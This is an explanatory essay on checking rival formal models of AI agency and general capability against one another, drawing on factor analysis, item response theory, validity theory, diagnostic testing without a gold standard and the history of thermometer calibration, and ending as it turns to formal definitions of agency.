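# Checking rival formal models of AI agency and general capability against one another

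## How researchers measure something they cannot observe

Agency is the pursuit of goals, and general capability is success at many different tasks. Researchers cannot observe either property of an AI system directly, so they write down a formal model, which is a set of mathematical assumptions that link the property to things they can record, such as moves in a game or marks on a test. They then use the model to infer the property from the records.

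Two formal models can give different answers about the same system. Suppose a program steers a piece through a maze, enters a dead end and stays there. A researcher who scores agency by how well some goal predicts the program's moves will give it a high score, since the goal of reaching the dead end predicts all of them. Another researcher, who scores agency by how much the available moves can change what the program later observes, will give it a low score, because hardly any move in a dead end changes anything. Likewise, one index of capability can rank a language model above its rival while another ranks it below. A laboratory can check two disagreeing thermometers against a calibrated standard, but no such standard exists for agency or general capability, so researchers can only compare the formal models with one another and with further data. Psychologists faced this problem long ago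 in measuring intelligence and anxiety, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from them.

### Constructs, indicators and latent variables

A construct is a theoretical quantity that researchers infer rather than observe. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term for traits such as latent hostility or the ability to plan experiments. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies it to a language model's mathematical reasoning, which researchers cannot measure the way they measure a person's height. An indicator is an observed score or behaviour that researchers take as evidence about a construct. Most indicators of capability are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

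A latent variable is the unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain the indicators. It is different from the construct, though the two are easily confused. A statistician can extract a latent variable from almost any table of scores, but calling it "reasoning" or "agency" is justified only if the measure has construct validity, the degree to which it reflects its intended construct.

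Agency and general capability are separate constructs and need separate indicators. A thermostat holds a room at a set temperature and can do nothing else, so it has something like a goal but almost no general capability. A language model that answers exam questions in fifty subjects succeeds at many tasks, but its answers alone do not show that it pursues any goal across situations. Researchers therefore infer agency mostly from a system's choices across situations, and capability mostly from its success across tasks. The two can be hard to separate in practice. A program that fails to reach the exit of a maze may lack the goal, or it may have the goal but lack the skill.

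One indicator is rarely enough to measure either construct. Kearns recounts that a language model can do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers, that answer keys can contain mistakes, and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score. Averaging several indicators tends to cancel the errors peculiar to each one and preserve the common signal, but only if those errors are independent. If every benchmark uses multiple-choice questions and a model is good at guessing from the wording of the options, all its scores rise together, and averaging does not remove the distortion. Error that measures have in common is called shared method error, and it makes them agree for reasons unrelated to the construct.

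### The factor model and the item response curve

The simplest mathematical link between constructs and indicators is the latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one system's scores on all the indicators, and f is the shorter list of its values on the latent variables. The table L contains the factor loadings, which measure how strongly each latent variable affects each indicator, and e is the error left over for each indicator.

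Suppose researchers give a large group of language models three mathematics benchmarks and a history quiz, then rescale the scores so that each indicator has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They assume two uncorrelated latent variables, mathematical ability and historical knowledge. One language model has a value of 1.5 for mathematical ability and −0.5 for historical knowledge.

| Indicator | Loading on mathematical ability | Loading on historical knowledge | Expected score |
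|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark A | 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Mathematics benchmark B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Mathematics benchmark C | 0.7 | 0 | 1.05 |
| History quiz | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.10 |

The expected score on the history quiz is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.10. If the language model in fact scores 0.65 on benchmark C, its error there is −0.40.

In practice, researchers observe only the scores, not f or L, and estimate the rest from how the scores rise and fall together across many systems. In this example, the correlation between two indicators is the sum of the products of their loadings, so benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and benchmark A correlates with the history quiz at only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. An exploratory analysis estimates every loading freely, while a confirmatory analysis fixes some in advance, like the three zeros in the table, and tests whether the data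 fit. A general factor is a single latent variable that loads on every indicator in a set.

When scores are rescaled like these, the square of an indicator's loading is the share of its variance that the latent variable explains. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this to show how a test can lose its meaning when it is given to machines instead of people. On one item of a standard personality inventory, respondents rate themselves as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance. When the researchers gave the inventory to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. This comparison treats repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which the researchers call disputable. GPT-4 still received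 a personality score, as a person would, but a reader could not tell from that score that the link to the trait had mostly gone.

For a single question that a system gets right or wrong, researchers use item response theory, which gives the chance of success from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The two-parameter version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates weak test-takers from strong ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Take a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A system of ability 0 answers it correctly 12% of the time, and a system of ability 2 answers it correctly 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so a right answer carries much less information about which system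 gave it.

Ability and difficulty on this curve have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying both by ten while dividing a by ten. A system can therefore score 150 on one capability scale and 3 on another without the scales conflicting. They conflict if they rank systems differently, differ in the relative gaps between them, or lead to different predictions.

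### Convergent and discriminant validity

Measures of the same construct should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less strongly with measures of other constructs, which is called discriminant validity. Kearns illustrates both with mathematics benchmarks. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a language model that scores above average on one should tend to score above average on the other. But if MATH correlates just as strongly with a history quiz as with FrontierMath, the scores give no reason to distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks, even if the models plainly solve mathematical problems.

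The invented figures above pass both tests. The mathematics benchmarks have correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with one another and 0.14 to 0.18 with the history quiz. If the correlations with history had also been around 0.6, a general factor would have explained the table about as well as a mathematical one. Kearns points out that this outcome is more likely with language models than with people, because models differ enormously in size and size affects performance on most tasks. A latent variable can therefore be a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.

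Sühr and colleagues raise the same concern using an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench. Its makers argue that it measures general intelligence because language models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on this one. The argument is circular because it assumes that the older benchmarks measure intelligence. If they measure something else, the correlation is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't measure intelligence either. All of the benchmarks might track the amount of computation used in training.

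Even when no indicator is perfect, correlations can limit the range of how much of a test's variance reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, where creativity by definition is independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) does not reflect creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that demands some creativity, 36% is a lower bound on the share that does, though a tentative one because the test and the problem may overlap in something irrelevant. The share due to creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range, but finding it does not require a perfect measure of creativity. With three measures of one construct and stricter assumptions about error, researchers can calculate how strongly each measure reflects the construct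 (its loading). A fuller design measures several traits with several methods to separate each trait from error shared by measures that use the same method.

### Three meanings of "checking"

When researchers say they have checked one formal model against another, they may mean that they compared the measures, how well the models fit, or their predictions about new data. These checks can give different results for the same pair of models.

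Researchers can compare two measures by applying both to the same systems and checking whether the results agree. The measures may rank the systems in the same order but give them different values. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, by repeating the original way of collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

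To compare fit, researchers fit two statistical models to the same data and check which reproduces it better, usually with a penalty for extra parameters. The result depends heavily on which indicators the data include. In the invented example, a model with mathematical ability as its only latent variable reproduces every correlation exactly as well as the model with two latent variables. Because the history quiz is the only indicator of historical knowledge, the simpler model can treat that knowledge as error without fitting any worse. If the data also included a second history quiz with the same loadings, the model with two latent variables would imply a correlation of 0.68 between the quizzes, while the simpler model, with its loadings unchanged, would imply 0.04.

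Held-out prediction tests a model on data not used to fit it. Researchers might use a capability model to forecast scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis, or use a hypothesis about a program's goal to forecast the program's moves in an unfamiliar maze. This test is harder to pass by accident than a test of fit, because a model flexible enough to match the quirks of old data will usually predict new data poorly. Kearns distinguishes studies that mainly aim to predict further benchmark scores from studies that aim to explain scores by clear, nameable capabilities. Held-out prediction serves the first aim but not necessarily the second, since a latent variable that really measures model size can predict very well and explain nothing about reasoning.

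### Three accounts of validity

None of these checks settles what makes a measure of agency or reasoning valid. Psychologists and philosophers have three main answers.

Cronbach and Meehl addressed the case where no accepted criterion exists. They held that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs, and they called the interlocking system of laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observations with one another, constructs with observations, or constructs with other constructs, but at least some must involve observations. A test measures a construct to the extent that its results fit the construct's place in the network. Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates at 0.50 with sweating palms after news of a failed examination, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety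 scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

On this account, people can come to trust a measure over the standard it started from. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch, because different observers read it alike, and because it revealed regularities that touch missed, such as steady melting points. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why it worked, and by then touch counted for little as evidence. The account also has an awkward consequence when researchers define a term differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces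 the first that it does not. If the two researchers with the maze mean different things by agency, they are in much the same position, and their results do not contradict each other.

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a property of what people conclude from test scores and do with them, rather than of the test itself. Kane (2013) later did the same in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The professional standards for testing in the United States also define validity this way, as the support that evidence and theory give to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lays out Kane's version as a chain of inferences from an observed performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in the real domain,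 and finally to a decision. Each step needs its own evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka work through such a chain for ImageNet and find that the scores support conclusions about which models classify images better, but not about how often a model will err on image classification in general.

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden set only two conditions for a test to be a valid measure of an attribute. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the scores. Correlation alone cannot meet the second condition. The loudness of thunder correlates closely with the brightness of lightning because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a microphone does not measure brightness, since brightness does not cause loudness. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists argue that when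 a test measures differences between individuals, the causal claim applies to those differences and does not carry over to the individual person. Applied to AI, the claim would be that differences in reasoning ability between language models cause differences in their scores, which would leave open what happens inside any one model.

### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that research on large language models (LLMs) should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks the causal account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an inner attribute and not merely to show the matching behaviour. On his reading, interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside neural networks, has mostly found mechanisms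 for narrow things such as addition or the location of Paris. A defender of the causal account could instead identify the capability with the behaviour. But success at one kind of task does not cause success at another, so what remains is a web of associations much like a nomological network. Messick and Kane concentrate on what follows from a score and leave the thing measured underdescribed, which is a serious gap when nobody agrees on what reasoning in an LLM is.

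In Freiesleben's proposal, researchers first write down a network for the capability, starting from a well-supported theory of human abilities. For reasoning, such a theory lists component tasks like continuing a number sequence, and it implies that reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers next build and validate a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into capability scores, and compare the correlations across many LLMs with those the network requires. If an LLM scores very high in reasoning and very low in working memory, researchers must revise either a benchmark or the network, and the data do not determine which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

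Psychology's record is a reason for caution. Cronbach and Meehl thought we would know what anxiety is once we knew all the laws involving it, but *ALIGNS* (2025) observes that those laws remain undiscovered seventy years later. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers use networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben replies that the obstacle was practical, because psychologists can hardly test the same people on dozens of constructs, whereas running more benchmarks on the same LLMs is easy. More benchmarks would address the shortage of data, but researchers would still lack the laws. Borrowing them from human psychology assumes that abilities are related in LLMs roughly as they are in people, which Freiesleben admits is far from obvious.

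The best reply on Messick and Kane's side comes from a paper that Freiesleben co-wrote with Zezulka, which treats the network as one more step in an inference. They argue that drawing a conclusion about a theoretical construct requires a theory that explains the construct and its relations to others, along with data that represent what the theory predicts one should observe. Someone who only wants to rank image classifiers doesn't need the network, so researchers have to say what they want to conclude before asking whether a measure is valid. Freiesleben concedes much of this when he cites Kane's view that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network, and mentions proposals to treat the accounts as complementary. The dispute is then largely about where to start, and his advice to begin with the construct's meaning seems right for one as unsettled as agency.

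The causal reply is more serious, because scores can fit a network without referring to anything of the intended kind. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of LLMs in psychology, points out that favourable statistics leave open what, if anything, a score refers to in the model. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's remark that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size" and answers that if a causal structure exists, it will produce correlations, so coherence with the network is at least necessary. This is true, but it does little to show that IntelliBench measures intelligence, because training computation would produce much the same correlations.

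Sühr and colleagues, who adopt Borsboom's definition, point out that LLMs can be experimented on in ways that people cannot, an advantage that Freiesleben's case underrates. Researchers can change a model's parameters, its training data or the order of the answer options, and check whether the scores change as the theory of the construct predicts. To find out whether a benchmark measures mathematical ability or only familiarity with its format, they could train one copy of a model on proofs and another on the format, then test both on mathematics in a different form. Cronbach and Meehl had a version of this idea in 1955. They noted that if coaching raises both a pupil's test score and the pupil's intellectual work in school, the test still counts as a measure of intellectual functioning, but not if coaching raises only the score. Such experiments can separate causes that correlations cannot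 distinguish. Researchers still need a theory to decide which changes count as changes in reasoning or in agency, so experiments cannot replace the network.

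## What agreement between measures can prove

### Three measures of one latent variable

Researchers can sometimes work out how good several imperfect measures are from nothing more than how well they agree. The simplest case is a factor model with three tests and one latent variable, all rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Write λ1, λ2 and λ3 for the loadings, and assume that the three errors are independent of one another and of the latent variable. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

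r12 = λ1 × λ2, r13 = λ1 × λ3, r23 = λ2 × λ3.

Multiplying r12 by r13 and dividing by r23 cancels λ2 and λ3, which leaves

λ1² = r12 × r13 / r23.

Suppose the correlations are r12 = 0.72, r13 = 0.63 and r23 = 0.56. Then λ1² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the first test's loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.8 for the second test and 0.7 for the third. The latent variable therefore explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests. Two tests would not be enough to determine the loadings, because loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same correlation of 0.72 as loadings of 1 and 0.72.

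The formula gives only the squares of the loadings, and reversing all three signs does not change the correlations. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2023) points out that with three mathematics tests, the researcher therefore has to decide whether the latent variable is mathematical ability or mathematical inability. That choice is harmless, but the latent variable is whatever the three tests have in common. If all three are in English, it may include skill at reading English, which the formula would count towards the loadings.

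### When two measures share an error

Now suppose tests 1 and 2 are both multiple-choice, and skill at guessing raises r12 from 0.72 to 0.82. This changes the estimated loadings even though the true loadings are the same.

| Test | True loading | Estimated loading | True share of variance explained | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shares an error with 2) | 0.9 | 0.96 | 81% | 92% |
| 2 (shares an error with 1) | 0.8 | 0.85 | 64% | 73% |
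| 3 (independent error) | 0.7 | 0.66 | 49% | 43% |

The two contaminated tests look better than they are, and the clean one looks worse than it is. So a researcher who tried to improve the battery by dropping the test that appears weakest would remove the only one with an independent error.

The fit does not reveal the problem. The wrong loadings reproduce the correlations of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.56 exactly, because the researcher has solved three equations for three unknowns and has no equation left to serve as a check. The model can still fail if the formula yields an impossible value, such as a squared loading above 1, but here r12 would have to exceed 0.89 for that to happen. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, 2016) shows that if a single latent variable explains the data, the correlation between two tests must move closer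 to zero when the other tests are held constant. The contaminated figures pass this check too, since r12 falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

### What a fourth measure adds

A fourth test gives researchers something to check. Let its loading be 0.6 and its error independent, so that it correlates at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with tests 1, 2 and 3. There are now six correlations and only four loadings to estimate, which leaves two constraints that the data can violate. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, state them as a pair of equalities:

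r12 × r34 = r13 × r24 = r14 × r23.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who used it in the early twentieth century to argue that one general intelligence lay behind school marks in classics, French, English and mathematics. With the clean correlations, all three products equal 0.302. If r12 is raised to 0.82, the first product becomes 0.344 while the other two remain 0.302, so a large enough sample would show that the model is wrong.

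The correlations alone would not show where the model is wrong. One way to repair it is to let tests 1 and 2 share an error that adds 0.10 to their correlation, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Another is to let tests 3 and 4 share an error instead, one that adds 0.05, with loadings of 0.96, 0.85, 0.66 and 0.56. Both repairs reproduce all six correlations exactly. To choose between them, a researcher has to know something that is not in the correlations, for example that tests 1 and 2 have the same multiple-choice format. The researcher can then estimate λ1 and λ2 from groups of three tests that do not include both test 1 and test 2, which gives 0.9 and 0.8. Subtracting the product of these loadings from the observed correlation gives the shared error, 0.82 − 0.72 = 0.10.

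Even this check can fail if all four tests share an error. Suppose each test picks up the shared error a third as strongly as it picks up the construct. Every correlation then rises by a ninth, the three products stay equal, and the loadings come out at 0.95, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.63. Adding more tests with the same flaw would not help.

The constraints can also fail when nothing is wrong with the tests, because they assume that scores rise in a straight line with the latent variable. Ying and colleagues show that if two of the four tests also depend on the square of the latent variable, the products differ even though that variable explains everything. In other cases the products agree even though the single-variable model is false. Benchmark scores for AI systems cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line is at best an approximation. The researchers derive a more general test that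 allows for curves. They applied it to data from four tests of spatial ability and to attitudes towards four kinds of dishonest behaviour, and both sets of data were consistent with a single latent variable.

### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Medicine has a yes-or-no version of the same problem. Doctors often want to know how accurate a new test is when they have no gold standard (a test they can treat as always right). Comparing the new test with an older, imperfect one makes the new test look worse than it is, because every mistake by the old test counts as a mistake by the new one.

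*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates without knowing who has the disease, using two tests in two populations. In one population, each person is positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four proportions add up to 1, so they supply three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the share of people with the disease and each test's false positive and false negative rates. A second population, where the disease is more or less common but the tests' error rates are the same, adds three numbers and only one unknown, which gives six equations for six unknowns. Three tests in a single population also work, because they give seven equations for seven unknowns, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains.

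The equations have a second solution in which the healthy and the sick are swapped. A test with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 3% becomes one with rates of 97% and 99%. Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. Deciding whether a factor is ability or inability is a similar step.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The equations give a prevalence of 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, with false negative rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, the false negative rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, well within the margin of error. This is good evidence for the estimated false negative rates, although the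 cultures came from the same sanatorium study that supplied the second group. The comparison does not test the false positive rates.

Hui and Walter's method assumes that, both among people with the disease and among people without it, a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely. They call this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is much less plausible for two skin tests on the arm, and with six equations for six unknowns, the fit could not have revealed a shared error.

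Adding more tests helps less than one would hope. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. It fitted a model that wrongly assumed independent errors to 504,000 simulated data sets. The model overestimated the share of patients that each of the two related tests detected, by a median of about 9 percentage points. The 95% intervals for these shares contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and only about 5% of the time in samples of 5,000 people, because the larger samples gave narrower intervals around the wrong value.

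The usual checks found a lack of fit in 65% to 74% of the data sets but were bad at locating it. A plot of the correlations the model failed to explain pointed to tests 1 and 2, the related pair, in 12% of the data sets and to tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 65%. In one setting, the shared error raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The fitted model implied 86% agreement for that pair, but as a result it implied only 79% for tests 3 and 4, which really agreed 82% of the time. The four-test example above involved the same kind of mistaken repair. The plots tended to find the right pair when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two, but a researcher without a gold standard does not know in advance which tests are more accurate.

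The practical remedy is to look at how the tests work and decide which ones are likely to share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this with four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests were laboratory assays that measure the same biological process, so the model allowed their errors to be related from the start. For AI, the equivalent is to check whether two measures share a question format, an automated grader or published scores before counting their agreement as evidence.

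### Different models, identical fit

Even with independent errors, correlations do not fully determine what the latent variables are when there is more than one. Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.64 with each other, as do two translation benchmarks, and every coding benchmark correlates at 0.32 with every translation benchmark. One researcher might explain this by a coding ability and a translation ability that correlate at 0.5, while another explains the same correlations by a general ability and an independent tendency to be better at code than at translation.

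| Benchmark | Coding ability | Translation ability | General ability | Leaning towards code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Coding B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Translation A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.40 |
| Translation B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.40 |

The first two columns of loadings belong to one model and the last two to the other. Both models give correlations of 0.64 within each pair and 0.32 across pairs, so no amount of data on these correlations can distinguish them. Psychologists call moving from one such solution to another rotation, because it turns the axes used to describe the same points. Only one of the models contains a general factor, so whether a researcher finds one can depend on which solution they prefer.

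Extra assumptions can reduce this freedom. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (2025) extends the three-measure result to several correlated latent variables. It shows that, under certain conditions on the distributions of the scores, the loadings are unique except for the order and scaling of the latent variables.

The shape of the scale is as arbitrary as its units, but matters more for claims about progress. A researcher can replace ability and difficulty in the item response curve with their exponentials and rewrite the formula so that it predicts exactly the same chance of success on every question. Three systems with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 then have abilities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress looks steady on the first scale and rapidly accelerating on the second, and no test result can show which scale is right.

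The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this point to AI. Building an index from many benchmarks requires assuming a curve that converts ability into expected scores. Researchers usually choose the logistic curve by convention, though other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. They also assume that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the systems but not the distances between them. The author thinks the choice of curve changes small gaps more than the broad picture, and worries more about the assumption of a common shape.

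### Rival causes of positive correlations

Statistical models can also produce identical numbers while assuming different causes for them. Human scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and so do AI systems' scores on many benchmarks. Spearman attributed the correlations in human scores to a single general ability that contributes to every test.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that the correlations between tests do not require a general factor. Thomson imagined ten tests whose scores were sums of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards between two and five, so no die affected all ten tests. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in each. One test with 20 dice and another with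 21 had five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

Thomson and some students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's own check for a general factor. Spearman's check treated a value near 1 as proof of such a factor, and the dice throws gave an average of 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to begin to distinguish this arrangement from one with a real general factor. He had chosen the arrangement deliberately, not at random, and he concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not tell the two cases apart, not that general ability is a fiction. AI benchmarks could overlap in the same way if one needed arithmetic and careful reading, another careful reading and coding, and a third coding and arithmetic.

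Thomson's later theory, in which each test samples from a large number of small mental units, has run into difficulties as an account of human intelligence. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, though they should sample few units. Forward and backward digit span, two closely related memory tests, correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although the theory predicts general impairment. This evidence comes from testing what else the theory implies, rather than from fitting the correlations better.

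In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their comparison is with lakes. If clean water, plant life and fish all support one another, good lakes will be better than bad ones in nearly every respect, although there is no single quantity of "lake quality" that causes the rest. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

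dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at the level it would reach alone plus the help it gets from the others.

If the limits of four abilities vary independently and with equal variance across people, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.2, the final levels all correlate at 0.67. Because the six correlations are equal, the constraints for four measures hold exactly, and the formula for three measures gives each ability a loading of 0.82 on a latent variable that does not exist as a separate cause. The independence assumption fails because the abilities influence one another, which is easy to overlook when the tests measure each ability perfectly.

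In *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, VanderWeele and Batty (2020) consider more generally what happens when at least one of two latent variables affects the other over the years. If the outside influences on them fade with time, the scores at a single point in time settle into a pattern that one latent variable can explain. Researchers had concluded from such data that questionnaires for anxiety and depression measure only general distress. But studies that follow people over time find that each condition makes the other more likely later, so one might expect a single factor even if the two conditions are distinct. If data from one point in time require two factors, that counts against a single underlying variable, but if one factor is enough, there may still be two variables that affect each other.

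Measurements over time can separate these explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* reports three rounds of tests on the same children. A model with a general factor fitted the changes worst, and a model in which vocabulary and reasoning support each other's growth fitted them best. This matched an earlier study, but it is evidence about two abilities in young children, not about intelligence as a whole. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* allows that a common cause, overlapping components and mutual support may all play a role. A single table of benchmark scores doesn't show how a language model's abilities change, but researchers could test copies saved at intervals during training, or train a model on one skill and see which others improve.

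### Comparing thermometers before there was a standard

The history of temperature measurement shows how much researchers can achieve without a true value for comparison. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells this history from the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early experimenters could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on any thermometer, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol one read 44°C and a water one read 26°C, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book. Experimenters couldn't find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

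The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this in the 1770s by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperatures. But this result depended on the assumption that a given amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, which the chemist John Dalton rejected.

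In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked the more modest question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed. When an air thermometer read 250°C, four of them read between 250.05°C and 253°C, and at 350°C two of them were 6.5°C apart. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore chose air over mercury for high temperatures, and he needed almost no assumptions about what heat is to do so. He still used mercury thermometers to correct for the air in the thin tubes of the apparatus, but there was so little of this air that any error mattered little, and his test required only the final readings to agree.

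This ruled out one instrument but didn't prove that the remaining one was right. A thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by about 3°C near 320°C, and the comparison alone could not show which was wrong. Several types of thermometer might each have been self-consistent but disagreed with one another, or no type might have been self-consistent. All air thermometers could also have shared an error. Physicists became more confident in gas thermometers after Lord Kelvin defined temperature through thermodynamics and experiments connected his definition to the behaviour of real gases.

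AI researchers can use Regnault's method now. They can split a set of benchmarks at random, calculate a capability index from each half, and check whether the two indices rank the systems in the same order. They can also describe the same maze in two equivalent ways and check whether a program's agency score changes. A measure that fails such a check is unreliable for that purpose, whatever the true value is.

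Regnault could reach his verdict because a body has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers in the same place disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. The analogy is weakest here, because nobody knows whether a language model has a single level of general capability. If coding benchmarks and translation benchmarks rank models differently, the index may be faulty, or there may be two capabilities and no single value to measure. Dividing the benchmarks at random rather than by subject makes a faulty index a more likely explanation for a disagreement, but it tests only whether the index is stable within that collection of benchmarks.

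Physicists also had fixed points. The temperature at which water boils depends on pressure, dissolved air and the vessel, so they eventually settled on the temperature of steam at standard pressure. Benchmark designers choose questions that separate current AI systems, so the benchmarks change as the systems do. Researchers can retest an old model with frozen parameters, but it gives them a reference point only for the abilities it has. AI researchers also lack a counterpart to thermodynamics. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes many current AI evaluations as ad hoc, with no coherent theory behind them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes, as encouragement, that people also had to invent the scales for length and temperature. Agreement on a convention could settle the units of an AI scale, but not whether there is one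 quantity to measure.

The French physicist Claude Pouillet provided a better model for combining imperfect measures. He used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically, to find the freezing point of mercury, and the results converged at around −40°C. The instruments worked in different ways, so their errors were unlikely to coincide. Two capability indices calculated from many of the same benchmark scores share most of their errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

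## Formal definitions of agency applied to the same agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI research. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use it for a program that calls software tools, for one that pursues an objective over many steps, and for one that adapts its behaviour over time. Mathematical definitions are more precise, but researchers have proposed several, and these can give different answers about the same system. The reason is easiest to see with an agent simple enough that one can calculate the answers by hand.

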